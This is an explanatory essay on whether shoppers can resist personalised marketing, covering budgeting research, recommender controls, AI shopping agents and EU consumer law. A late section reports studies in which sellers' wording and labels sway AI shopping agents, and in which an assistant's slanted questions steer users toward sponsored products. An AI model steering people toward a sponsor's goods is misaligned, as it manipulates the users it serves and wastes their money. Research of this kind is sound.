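A shop can sometimes weaken an influence on shoppers without asking them to notice it. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. Participants saw a prediction of how much they would like a joke, read the joke and rated it. For some jokes, the researchers raised or lowered the real prediction by one star.

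When the display gave a precise number, people rated jokes 0.80 stars higher after seeing a raised prediction than after seeing a lowered one. The alterations had added two stars to the difference between the predictions, so ratings shifted by about 40% of that false difference. With a simple display like a thumbs up or down, the gap in ratings was 0.45 stars, or about 22%. Graphical bars reduced the bias almost as much, with gaps of 0.48 to 0.49 stars. In a second experiment, however, graphics had no clear advantage over numbers when the researchers altered real predictions. The bias was larger when people gave their own rating in the format they had just seen.

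Leaving out the predicted ratings may work better. *Effects of personalized and aggregate top-N recommendation lists on user preference ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports three laboratory experiments in which lists of recommended items did not noticeably bias people's opinions of those items. The bias returned when the researchers added numerical ratings to the lists.

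This would help people judge more accurately how much they liked what they had bought, and give the recommender better data. It would help less with choosing what to buy, because the order of a list can strongly affect that choice, as it did in the headphone trial. Shoppers would also lose some useful information when the predictions were accurate.

### The costs of warning people

Warnings take up time and soon stop working. If a browser showed 50 warnings a day and each took five seconds to read and close, a person would spend about 25 hours a year on them. Most people would start closing them unread long before the year ended. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues note that warnings have to keep changing to hold people's attention.

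People who learn to distrust sellers may also ignore honest messages. A shopper who ignores every countdown timer will avoid the false ones but may miss a real deadline. Others may give up trying to protect themselves. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues describe a study of Swedish students who were aware of online manipulation and annoyed by it, but thought it impossible to avoid.

Disclosure can also give sellers an excuse. A shop that prints "Sponsored" in small type can tell disappointed customers that they knew the listing was an ad, even if the label didn't help them choose. Sellers may also disclose mainly when it suits them. Li (2026), in *Signaling in Paid Product Placements*, reports that influencers on the streaming site Twitch choose strategically when to disclose sponsorship prominently. Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*,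 found that more posts carried labels after Germany tightened its rules for influencers, but sponsored content also increased by 12%. Posts with hidden sponsorship also made up a larger share of the posts people saw.

### Where the chain breaks

Most people already know that sellers try to influence them, so a campaign that only repeats this will achieve little. A campaign that shows people how a tactic harms them personally might do more, since many doubt that it does.

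Helping shoppers notice a sales tactic is most useful when they can easily refuse it. If a man buying a jacket online learns to look for pre-ticked boxes, he can remove a $12 spray from his order with one tap. Clear labels could also help someone who would otherwise mistake a paid post for a friend's opinion.

Warnings, labels and awareness seem to fail most often when the shopper has to resist the marketing. A shopper needs no help to notice a ten-minute countdown, and he may hurry anyway. Telling him that a clip of four friends on a hillside was targeted at him would not make the scene less appealing.

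There is least evidence that awareness leads people to choose better. A shopper watching a clip that promotes a jacket could learn from a label that the clip is a paid advertisement, but not that his old raincoat would do or that another shop sells a similar jacket for less. The label also wouldn't remind him that he had meant to spend the money on visiting his sister.

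## Does budgeting or financial education restore control over spending?

Unlike a label, a budget might have reminded the man of the trip to see his sister. Suppose he takes home $2,400 a month. On payday he sets aside $1,900 for rent, food and bills and $200 for the trip, which leaves $300 for everything else. By the time the clip appears, he has $90 left, which is less than the jacket costs. He decided weeks ago what he could afford, so he doesn't have to weigh the jacket against the friends on the hillside.

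Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana recommend budgeting in this order, but their Theorem 4 can't show whether it works for real people. It could fail in several ways:

- The limit may be wrong. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, point out that people can't foresee everything they will want to buy, so they allow too much or too little for a category and then buy too much or too little of it.
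- He may not keep track, and so not know that only $90 is left.
- His income may vary. UVA Darden, a business school, describes research by its professor Chuck Howard which found that gig workers tend to overestimate what they will earn.
- The checkout may offer credit. If he pays for the jacket in four instalments of $35, the first one fits within his $90.

### Two reviews of financial education

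The two best-known reviews of financial education reach opposite conclusions. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) combined 201 studies, 90 of which tested some form of teaching, and found that teaching explained about 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 randomised experiments and found that education improved both knowledge and behaviour by amounts the paper describes as economically meaningful.

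A figure like 0.1% of the variation makes the effect look smaller than it is. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.032. In a group of 200 people where half took a course and about half keep emergency savings, that correlation means about three more savers among the 100 who took the course than among the 100 who didn't. In the 15 randomised trials that Fernandes and colleagues found, the average correlation was only 0.009, or about one extra saver, and was not clearly different from zero. For comparison, a course that improved behaviour by a tenth of a standard deviation would produce five extra savers.

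The reviews disagree partly because they cover different trials. The earlier review covered 15 trials with about 23,000 people, while the later one covered 76 with over 160,000. Programmes also vary so much that the average effect depends on which ones a review includes. The earlier review also included studies with weaker designs, but these found larger effects than the randomised trials did, so they don't explain its pessimistic conclusion.

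The two teams also differ over how financial education compares with other teaching. Fernandes and colleagues calculated that it explained 0.44% of the variation in financial knowledge, whereas science and maths teaching explained 2.25% of the variation in knowledge of those subjects. Kaiser and colleagues found that its effects were similar to those of education in other fields, and their result held when they allowed for journals' preference for publishing positive findings. Kaiser and colleagues' review is the better guide to whether financial education has any effect, because it includes five times as many randomised trials.

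Fernandes and colleagues may still be right that timing matters. They estimated that one hour of teaching just before a decision has about the same effect as 12 hours ten months earlier. After about 18 months, even 24 hours of teaching had no detectable effect. They therefore favour "just in time" education, such as a lesson on mortgages for people about to take one out. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from comparing different courses, and only 29 papers reported the delay. Lessons are especially hard to time for shopping, because nobody knows when the next tempting clip will appear.

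What a course teaches also matters. In a survey of 543 Americans, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about finance reported better financial behaviour on all five of their measures. When the researchers controlled for numeracy, willingness to take risks, confidence in finding information and a habit of planning, the link remained statistically significant for only one measure. People who liked to plan their spending were much more likely to have an emergency fund, regardless of their financial knowledge. The survey can't show that a course would turn someone into a planner, but it suggests that practice at planning could help more than facts about finance.

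The earlier review measured outcomes such as saving, debt, investment, retirement planning and unnecessary fees, but not whether people could resist a sales pitch. Someone could learn to choose a better pension and still buy just as much on impulse.

### Do people who budget spend less?

In *The Influence of Budgets on Consumer Spending*, Lukas and Howard (2021) studied what happened when users of Money Dashboard, a British personal finance app, set themselves monthly budgets. The app recorded spending from users' bank accounts and cards, including in the months before they set a budget.

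| Category | Spending above budget, adjusted for price changes | Fall in spending after one month | Fall in spending after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinking | 34% | 15% | 29% |
| Groceries | 24% | 7% | 12% |
| Fuel | About 0% | 24% | 12% |

Budgeters missed their food and drink targets by a wide margin but still spent less than before, and the reduction grew over six months. The fuel figures are harder to interpret because fuel prices fell by about 16% during the study. Lukas and Howard also compared budgeters with similar app users who had not set a budget. In the first month, the budgeters cut their spending by about £40 more on dining and drinking and about £34 more on groceries.

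In UVA Darden's *Here's How To Build a Better Personal Budget* (2024), the researchers say that optimistic budgets "led to a 21.9% reduction in spending" compared with not budgeting. That wording is too strong for the app data, because people chose whether to budget. Someone who normally spends £200 a month on restaurants might set a budget after spending £260 in an unusual month. If they then went back to £200, their spending would fall by 23% even if the budget had no effect. A return to normal spending can't easily explain why spending kept falling for six months, but a decision to cut back could explain both the budget and the fall. The comparison matched people on age, salary, how often they used the app and other factors, but not on how much they wanted to save.

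Lukas and Howard also ran an experiment in which 340 Americans kept a spending diary for a week. One group estimated their spending for the coming week, while the other first recalled what they had spent the week before. The first group gave lower estimates (an average of $190, against $255) and then reported spending less ($374, against $498). This fits the idea that a low target restrains people even when they overshoot it. But the gap in spending was nearly twice the gap in estimates, so something else may have contributed, such as people getting better at noticing and reporting purchases after recalling last week's.

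For the published version, Lukas and Howard (2022) added a field experiment with members of a Canadian credit union and again concluded that optimistic budgets help people cut spending. They also found that impulsive people overshot their budgets by more, mainly because they set lower budgets rather than because they spent more. A shopper who keeps breaking a budget may therefore have set an ambitious one rather than have unusually weak self-control.

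A larger randomised trial found no benefit. Common Cents Lab's *Measuring Spending With Budgeting* describes a 13-week test in 2019 on Clarity Money, an American finance app. All 9,035 participants had tapped an invitation to take control of their budget. Some then saw a summary of their recent spending, others set a single weekly budget, and others also set category budgets. Average spending was $676 in the summary group, $681 in the single-budget group and $673 in the category-budget group, and the differences were not statistically significant. A 21.9% fall from the summary group's average would have been about $148.

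More people dropped out of the versions that took more effort, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. But if the keenest people stayed, that should have made budgeting look better than it was. The trial also compared budgets with a spending summary, which might have helped people by itself. Clarity Money users looked at their budgets only about once every three weeks, whereas Money Dashboard users logged in nearly six times a month. This infrequent use might also explain the result, although people who checked their Clarity Money budgets more often did no better.

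Budgets probably help some people who have already decided to spend less, but giving everyone a budgeting tool probably achieves little. The results of financial education can be similarly hard to interpret. FCAC, Canada's financial consumer agency, followed up people who had not budgeted before its education programme. Of those who had a budget a year and a half later, 70% were keeping up well with their financial commitments, compared with 45% of those who still had none. Budgeting may have helped them, but people whose income comfortably covers their bills may also find it easier to start budgeting.

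Apps could send alerts so that people don't have to remember to check their spending. *In-Store Spending Dynamics* (2018) found that showing shoppers their running total changed how they spent during a trip. But knowing the total doesn't always stop people from buying more. In a hypothetical experiment, Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Learning from the lab* found that telling people they had already overspent their budget made no meaningful difference to how many would order food, though it made them more likely to say they would cut back later. Wrapp, Middleton and colleagues similarly found that budgeting and investment apps raised users' awareness more than they changed behaviour, and added to some users' stress about money.

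### Limits that fade or backfire

People may feel less bound by an earlier spending decision by the time an offer arrives. Choe and Kan randomly assigned 461 students to set a budget for a class ring either three or ten weeks before ordering it. Both groups set similar budgets, but those who set theirs ten weeks ahead were more willing to exceed them. A monthly budget at least gives people a regular chance to renew the decision.

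Setting a price limit for a single item can raise spending. Larson and Hamilton (2012) found in *When Budgeting Backfires* that a limit can make people prefer more expensive, higher-quality items, and they propose that it does so by making people feel they have already dealt with the price. Suppose a shopper decides to pay no more than $150 for a jacket and finds one for $90 and a nicer one for $140. Without the limit, he might ask whether the nicer jacket is worth another $50, but since both are within it, he may just choose the one he likes better.

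BYU News' *Budgeting backfires* reports that people who started with a price in mind spent up to 50% more. The effect appeared in all six experiments, but it disappeared when the researchers drew people's attention back to price after they had judged quality. Larson thought the benefits of budgeting probably still outweighed this drawback. The man could protect himself by comparing the two prices again before paying, or by asking what else he would do with the $50.

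### Limits that act at the moment of purchase

Courses and budgets work only if shoppers remember them at the right time, whereas a limit built into a phone or bank card doesn't depend on memory. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested such limits on screen time. About 2,000 American adults, recruited in 2020, installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for other apps, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app, and most people could not reopen it immediately.

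Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media, web browsers and YouTube than people without it. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 78% set ones tight enough to constrain them and were still using them in the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that they expected to need help sticking to their plans.

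In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 12 minutes a day lower between three and six weeks after the payments ended. A short break from shopping apps might also weaken a habit, though the experiment didn't test this.

These results probably overstate what most people would gain from the limits on an ordinary phone, because the participants had volunteered and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. The experiment also measured screen time rather than spending, and a person could use an app for 22 minutes less and still buy the same things.

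The effect of a limit probably also depends on how easily people can override it. People may abandon a strict limit because it is too inconvenient, while one they can dismiss with a tap may do very little. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, randomly varied whether people could extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. The comparison between these versions was still forthcoming in June 2026. Allcott and colleagues note that the tools built into most phones let people override limits immediately.

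A waiting period for purchases relies on temptation fading faster than a considered reason to buy. Suppose a $140 jacket is worth $120 to a man on reflection, but a video clip makes it feel worth $60 more, and this extra halves every hour. He would buy the jacket at first, when it feels worth $180, but not two hours later, when it feels worth $135. If his old raincoat leaked and the jacket were worth $160 to him on reflection, he would still buy it the next day. So the delay can stop an impulse purchase without ruling out a useful one. A seller can discourage waiting with a countdown, because a shopper who waits may lose a genuine discount.

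Deleting saved card details adds a shorter delay. Having to find a wallet and type in a card number might make shoppers reconsider, as the payment page did in the experiment by Zac and colleagues. Blocking a card from certain shops or freezing it overnight is stricter, but a freeze is not much of an obstacle if the man can lift it in seconds. With any of these measures, he can still use another card or an instalment plan.

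The advantage of the devices over education is that the man needs to make a good decision only once, at a calm moment. But he has to know that he needs a device. Even after a reminder of their recent use, people in the phone experiment underestimated how much they would use the apps by about 4%, and roughly two-fifths didn't want to change their phone use at all. Education could help by showing people what they spend and then helping them set a limit on the spot.

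### A trial against marketing itself

None of these studies tested whether budgeting lessons protect people from personalised marketing. A trial in which lessons reduced spending wouldn't be enough to show that they do. Suppose people without lessons spend $300 a month on optional purchases with an ordinary feed and $330 with a personalised one. If people with lessons spend $280 and $310, the lessons have saved them $20, but the personalised feed still adds $30. If they spend $280 and $285, the lessons have also cut the feed's effect to $5.

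Researchers would therefore need to randomise both the lessons and the feed. They could add a group that sets a waiting period before buying, to compare its effect with that of education. They would have to record spending across all of a person's accounts, because someone who avoids a purchase in one shop may make it in another. Some weeks later, they should also explain to people how the feed chose the products they bought and ask whether they endorse those purchases. Lower spending alone would not show a gain in autonomy, since people may have cut back by giving up things they value.

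Such a trial would have to be large. If the standard deviation of optional spending between people is $300, detecting a saving of $15 a month takes about 6,300 people in each group. Detecting a difference in how well the lessons work on two kinds of feed takes even more. The trial would also need to run for at least 18 months to show whether any benefit lasts. The wallet trial planned in Aguascalientes can't answer this question because it doesn't compare people who have had budgeting lessons with people who haven't.

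### People with little money or time

Critics object that financial education makes consumers responsible for problems that low pay and aggressive selling cause. The evidence partly supports this objection. In the review by Fernandes and colleagues, education explained 0.06% of the variation in behaviour in studies of people on low incomes, compared with 0.12% in general samples. In the earlier example, that means two to three extra savers per hundred instead of three to four.

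Interventions that treat the problem as a mistake can also fail when people lack money. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) tested two changes to a credit card app, one that made the minimum payment less visible and one that gave cardholders the option to pay half the bill. After six monthly statements, neither had increased what people paid, and many cardholders had little cash available.

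In another field experiment, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues hid the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. The share of people who paid exactly the minimum fell by 23%, but credit card debt did not fall significantly. Fewer people set up automatic payments, so more people missed payments. Encouraging better habits can therefore harm people who are short of cash.

Budgeting takes time and can be unpleasant. In interviews for the Clarity Money project, Common Cents Lab found that people put off making a budget and disliked revisiting past decisions, and that some would rather not know they had overspent. A parent with two jobs may have good reasons to use a free hour for something else. Fernandes and colleagues put the public cost of financial education at billions of dollars a year worldwide, including the value of whatever else people could have done or learned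 in that time.

People on low incomes may still benefit, though. An unwanted $140 jacket hurts a household with $150 in the bank more than one with $15,000, so a cheap way to avoid buying it would help the poorer household more. Not all supporters of education claim that it is enough. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also call for regulation, and criticise people who blame unhealthy diets on laziness when nutritious food is hard to afford. Lukas, who recommends budgeting, says in the University of St Andrews' *Don’t abandon your budget* that a budget "will not solve the cost of living problem", particularly for people in extreme poverty.

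The objection is strongest when a course replaces help that people need more. If a household's essentials cost more than it earns, a budget can show when the money will run out but can't cover the shortfall.

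## Can shoppers take control of the recommender?

A budget limits the man's spending but doesn't change what the feed shows him, so Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also advise shoppers to treat recommendations as a way to explore, not a definitive guide, and to adapt them to their own values. Suppose he does need a jacket, and a shop recommends three. To follow the advice, he has to know what he wants from a jacket, have some idea of what the shop gains by putting those three first, and be able to find jackets that aren't on the list. He also has to trust his own judgement when it conflicts with the recommendations.

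### Following bad recommendations

Many people trust a recommender over their own judgement, even when they can see a better option. Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, asked 157 people to choose one of six portable phone chargers. Two were plainly bad choices because each matched another charger except that it cost more or held less charge. About 9% of people chose a bad charger when there were no recommendations. When software recommended the bad ones, supposedly based on each person's answers to some questions, 49% chose them.

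Looking carefully first did not prevent this. In another experiment, some people chose a pair of headphones before they saw any recommendation. When the software then recommended an inferior pair, 38% changed their choice, compared with 14% when it recommended a good one. Having only two features to compare instead of nine didn't help either.

A shopper who knows little about chargers might reasonably assume that the software has spotted something the listing leaves out. Familiarity with the options seemed to help people resist poor recommendations. In a scenario about treating an injured muscle, 21% of people without practice chose a treatment that the researchers considered inferior when an expert-sounding system recommended it, compared with 4% when the system sounded new and untested. Among people who had first compared every pair of treatments, the system's apparent expertise made no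 clear difference. Each group had only about 30 people.

Education had a narrower effect. Reading an article about fake news cut the share of people who chose a bad charger from 35% to 18% on a suspicious-looking website, but made no clear difference on an ordinary one. Teaching people to distrust all software would also have a drawback, because earlier research found that people often reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement.

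### Feedback buttons

A shopper could try to get better recommendations instead of resisting them one by one. Many platforms have buttons for this. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested four of YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
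| Not interested | 11% |

Even the best control let through more than half of the videos it should have stopped, and Mozilla found that unwanted videos came back over time. One participant complained that users "routinely have to prune things away". According to Engadget, some people resorted to watching videos while logged out.

On TikTok, what people watch may affect their recommendations more than the buttons they press. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests that used automated accounts and found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, especially if the account watched for longer. In some tests, more deliberate signals may have had no effect. The results had changed significantly in three years, so advice on how to train a feed can quickly go out of date. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which developed a way to test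 the controls in TikTok's phone app, adds that a control can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect.

These studies tested video recommendations. Shoppers face a further difficulty because they can't tell the software exactly what they mean. If the man presses "not interested" under the waxed jacket, the software might stop showing him that jacket, that brand or all outdoor clothing, and he has no button to say that he wants to spend less.

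### Training the feed by changing one's behaviour

People also try to influence recommendations through what they watch, play or skip. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 750 people and a music player built for the study. Each participant read one of three descriptions of how the player learned people's tastes. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it mainly used listening time.

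Half of the participants also expected personalised recommendations at the end, and behaved differently from the others. This suggests that people were trying to shape their future recommendations, not just doing what the description seemed to ask for. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported using similar strategies on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

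Many users are therefore less passive than critics of recommenders might suppose. But Cen and colleagues told their participants what the software took into account, whereas users of a real feed usually have to guess. Someone who thinks likes matter most might watch a jacket clip to the end without liking it, and then see more jackets. Even a successful strategy can mean skipping things one would have enjoyed. The experiment measured how people behaved but did not test whether their recommendations improved.

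### Switching personalisation off

The EU requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This option removes the shopper's history from the ranking, but a shop could still rank products to serve its own aims, such as by showing everyone its most profitable jackets first. If personalisation is on by default, many people will probably never change the setting, just as many shoppers leave pre-ticked boxes alone.

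Shoppers who do change the recommender may lose some of its benefits. Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, estimated from a field experiment at a retailer that recommendations created gains worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer captured two-thirds of this as extra revenue, and customers received the rest through lower prices, about $1.27 for every $100 of sales. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) reports that recommendations were most useful where prices varied widely or people's tastes differed. A shopper who turns them off may therefore lose more when buying a lamp than when buying batteries.

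The Wayfair experiment also suggests that shoppers gain from personalisation. But Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, points out that Wayfair's customers did not know when their rankings weren't personalised. They may have trusted the top results as much as usual. Someone who deliberately turns personalisation off can search more carefully, and may be trying to buy less. None of these experiments followed people who had made that choice.

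Turning personalisation off may also leave its earlier effects in place, as it seemed to in the X experiment.

### Choosing a better algorithm

Shoppers might instead want to choose who ranks the products. In 1997, Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined that companies other than the shops would run recommenders, so that people could pick the one that suited them. Schleef tested whether people can recognise a better recommender and how much they would pay for it.

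Participants chose between lotteries that paid $10, $5 or nothing, because it is easier to calculate what a lottery is worth to someone than what a sofa is. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a 50% chance of $10. In each later round, software selected ten lotteries from a set of 20 and ranked them. One algorithm ranked them by their value to the participant. The other, the "platform" algorithm, also took account of what each lottery would cost to pay out:

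platform score = value to the participant − expected payout ÷ $10

For a cautious person whose utility is the square root of the payout, a guaranteed $5 has a value of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting its cost of 0.50 gives a score of 0.21. A lottery with equal chances of $10 and $5 has a value of 0.85 and a cost of 0.75, so it scores 0.10. The platform algorithm ranks the guaranteed $5 higher, even though the lottery never pays less and pays twice as much half the time.

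Participants spent ten rounds with each algorithm without being told how they differed. They chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average with the platform algorithm than with the better one. They also adapted to the platform algorithm, taking its top-ranked lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the better algorithm.

Schleef then gave each person $1 to influence which algorithm would run the last ten rounds. Each algorithm started with a 50% chance, and every 2 cents moved that chance by one percentage point, so spending the full dollar guaranteed a person's choice. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Schleef reported that people paid an average of 13 cents for the better algorithm. Of the 298 participants, 150 paid for it, 60 paid nothing and 88 paid for the worse one. People paid only about 15 cents more for each extra dollar they stood to gain from the better algorithm. Schleef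 concluded that people underestimate the benefit of a better recommender.

The 15-cent figure doesn't support that conclusion. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, so it was worth half the difference between the two, or 35 cents at the average difference of $0.70. Spending the dollar made financial sense only if the difference was above $2, and Schleef showed in the July 2026 version that it was below that whatever a person's attitude to risk. Unless people cared about saving time or effort, they did best by paying nothing. In the July analysis, which covered 284 people, the 15 cents fell to about 8, which could be chance.

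Both versions still show that what people paid had little to do with how much they gained. About three in ten people paid for the algorithm that served them worse, even though the screen showed all the odds. Products are harder to compare than lotteries, so shoppers may have even more trouble telling which recommender is better.

That could weaken the market for better recommenders. Suppose an honest recommender saves a shopper $40 a year and costs $25 to run, while a poor one saves nothing and earns commissions from sellers. If shoppers can't tell them apart and think each is equally likely to be the honest one, they will pay at most $20. The honest company then can't cover its costs, even though its service is worth more than that to shoppers, while the poor one can be free because of its commissions. Shops also have little reason to let an outside company rank their products.

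Independent tests of recommenders might help, as they do for washing machines, because shoppers would not have to judge a recommender from experience alone. Schleef's participants had no such test results. Schleef also thinks platforms could profitably charge for better recommendations, since people were willing to pay something on average. The social network Bluesky already lets its users choose between feeds.

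### Sending an AI agent to shop

An AI agent that shops for someone could make a shop's ranking matter less, because the agent can read hundreds of listings without getting tired. *How to use Alexa for Shopping*, a guide cited in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), describes an assistant that can compare products, check past prices and buy an item automatically when it reaches a target price.

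In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how three AI models choose products. In a mock shop, each model saw eight products in two rows and bought one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then took a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time and estimated how much each change would affect that percentage.

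| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", but more likely to choose those the shop endorsed, and a shop could endorse whatever it most wanted to sell. They were also more likely to choose products in the top row. The combined estimates for the label and the row suggest that if a seller paid to move a product from the bottom row to the top, its chance of being chosen would rise from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with a "Sponsored" label. Advertising could therefore still be worth paying for when AI models do the shopping.

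The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. The agents were much better at following explicit instructions, and made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or choose a particular brand or colour. Telling them to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. When they were also told to put price first, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

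Sellers can exploit these tendencies. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by almost 24 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth in money. They showed seven models pairs of equally good headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the changes in wording looked equally powerful when prices were equal, with the models choosing the favoured product at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $30 on a $140 jacket.

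A claim that thousands of people have bought a product may be useful information, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Another result is harder to defend. Models would accept one of the largest price increases to get a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" instead of one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns".

Newer models have replaced many of those in these experiments and may behave differently, but updates don't always remove a bias. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. However, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested models that chose between sellers on Amazon, and suggests that agents designed around the user's priorities could counter Amazon's algorithm for picking a default seller.

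### Assistants that ask questions

Shopping agents raise a dilemma that Koralus (2025) describes in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. People may find decisions too complicated to act effectively without AI, but if they use it, they may end up following whatever the software suggests, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

Sunstein argues that nudges are unavoidable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that this is like calling every old city a product of urban planning, when many grew up without a plan. He also points out that many choices come out roughly the same however they are presented. So it doesn't follow that designers may as well steer people towards whatever the designers think best.

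Koralus proposes assistants that work more like Socrates, asking questions that help people reach their own judgements. Such an assistant might ask the man what is wrong with his old raincoat, how often he would wear the new jacket and what else he could do with $140. This would be a form of value deliberation, and it could remind him of his sister after the clip had made him stop thinking about her.

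The proposal is a set of design principles that hasn't been tested as a product. Few people want to discuss their values before buying toothpaste, so the assistant would have to save its questions for purchases that matter. Its questions can also steer shoppers towards a particular product. For example, an assistant paid by the jacket's maker could ask the man how he wants to look on his walks and never ask whether he needs a jacket. In 40 simulated shopping cases, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) found that an AI model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after a question designed to favour it. The targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none.

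### Who pays the agent?

An agent that earns a 5% commission makes $7 when the man buys the jacket and nothing when it advises him to keep his raincoat. If he pays the agent a monthly fee instead, it earns the same either way, so it has less reason to push the sale. But a fee doesn't make the agent harder to fool. In experiments by Allouah, Buecheler and their colleagues, sellers' wording influenced models that nobody had paid to favour a product.

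The man's instructions also affect whether delegation restores his autonomy. If he asks only for "a good jacket", the model's own tendencies will determine much of the choice. When Allouah and colleagues made a similarly open request for a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The man would then depend on the model's ranking instead of the shop's, and the next model update could change what he gets without his noticing.

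Suppose he instead asks for a waterproof jacket under $100 and tells the agent to buy nothing until he has booked the trip to see his sister. His own priorities would then explain most of the purchase, so on Enoch's account the choice would be more fully his, even though software made it. He would still need a way to check the agent's work, such as a list of the jackets it rejected and why.

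## What would laws require of sellers and platforms, and do such rules work?

Budgets, feedback buttons and shopping agents all leave the man with the jacket to protect himself. A law can put some of that work on the seller. Legislators worried about the pre-ticked box that added a $12 bottle of waterproofing spray to his order could require the shop to do any of four things:

- disclose that the spray is optional, so that he can untick the box if he notices it
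- offer a choice, such as a button that removes every extra at once
- change the default, so that he gets the spray only if he ticks the box himself
- stop selling extras at the checkout altogether

Disclosure requires the most effort from shoppers and a ban requires the least, but a ban also inconveniences people who wanted the spray. EU law already uses all four approaches, and the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend each of them.

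| What the company must do | Existing EU rules | Proposed in the Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Say when software has personalised a price | Label every paid influencer post; show the real-money value of items in games |
| Offer a choice | Very large platforms must offer recommendations without profiling | Let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use |
| Change the default | No charging for extras through pre-ticked boxes | No paid plan after a free trial unless the customer accepts it |
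| Stop | No manipulative interfaces on online platforms; no AI manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No manipulative interfaces at any trader; ten banned designs |

### European rules already in force

A European shopper who pays for the spray because of a pre-ticked box can claim the money back under a rule that has applied since 2014. False countdowns have been illegal for longer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists falsely stating that an offer will end very soon among the practices that are always unfair.

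The Digital Services Act added a broader ban for online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. Article 25 forbids them from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But as *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains, Article 25 doesn't apply to shops that only sell their own goods, or to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. The directive covers most selling to consumers, so the second exception excludes much of what a shopper might complain about.

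Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option for recommendations without profiling. The option's effect depends heavily on how a platform presents it. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds but kept returning people to the profiled version. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users make a lasting choice.

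Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Article 5 would therefore probably allow a chatbot that quietly steers someone to a sponsored novel, but it might prohibit one that talks people into a ruinous investment.

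### American and British rules

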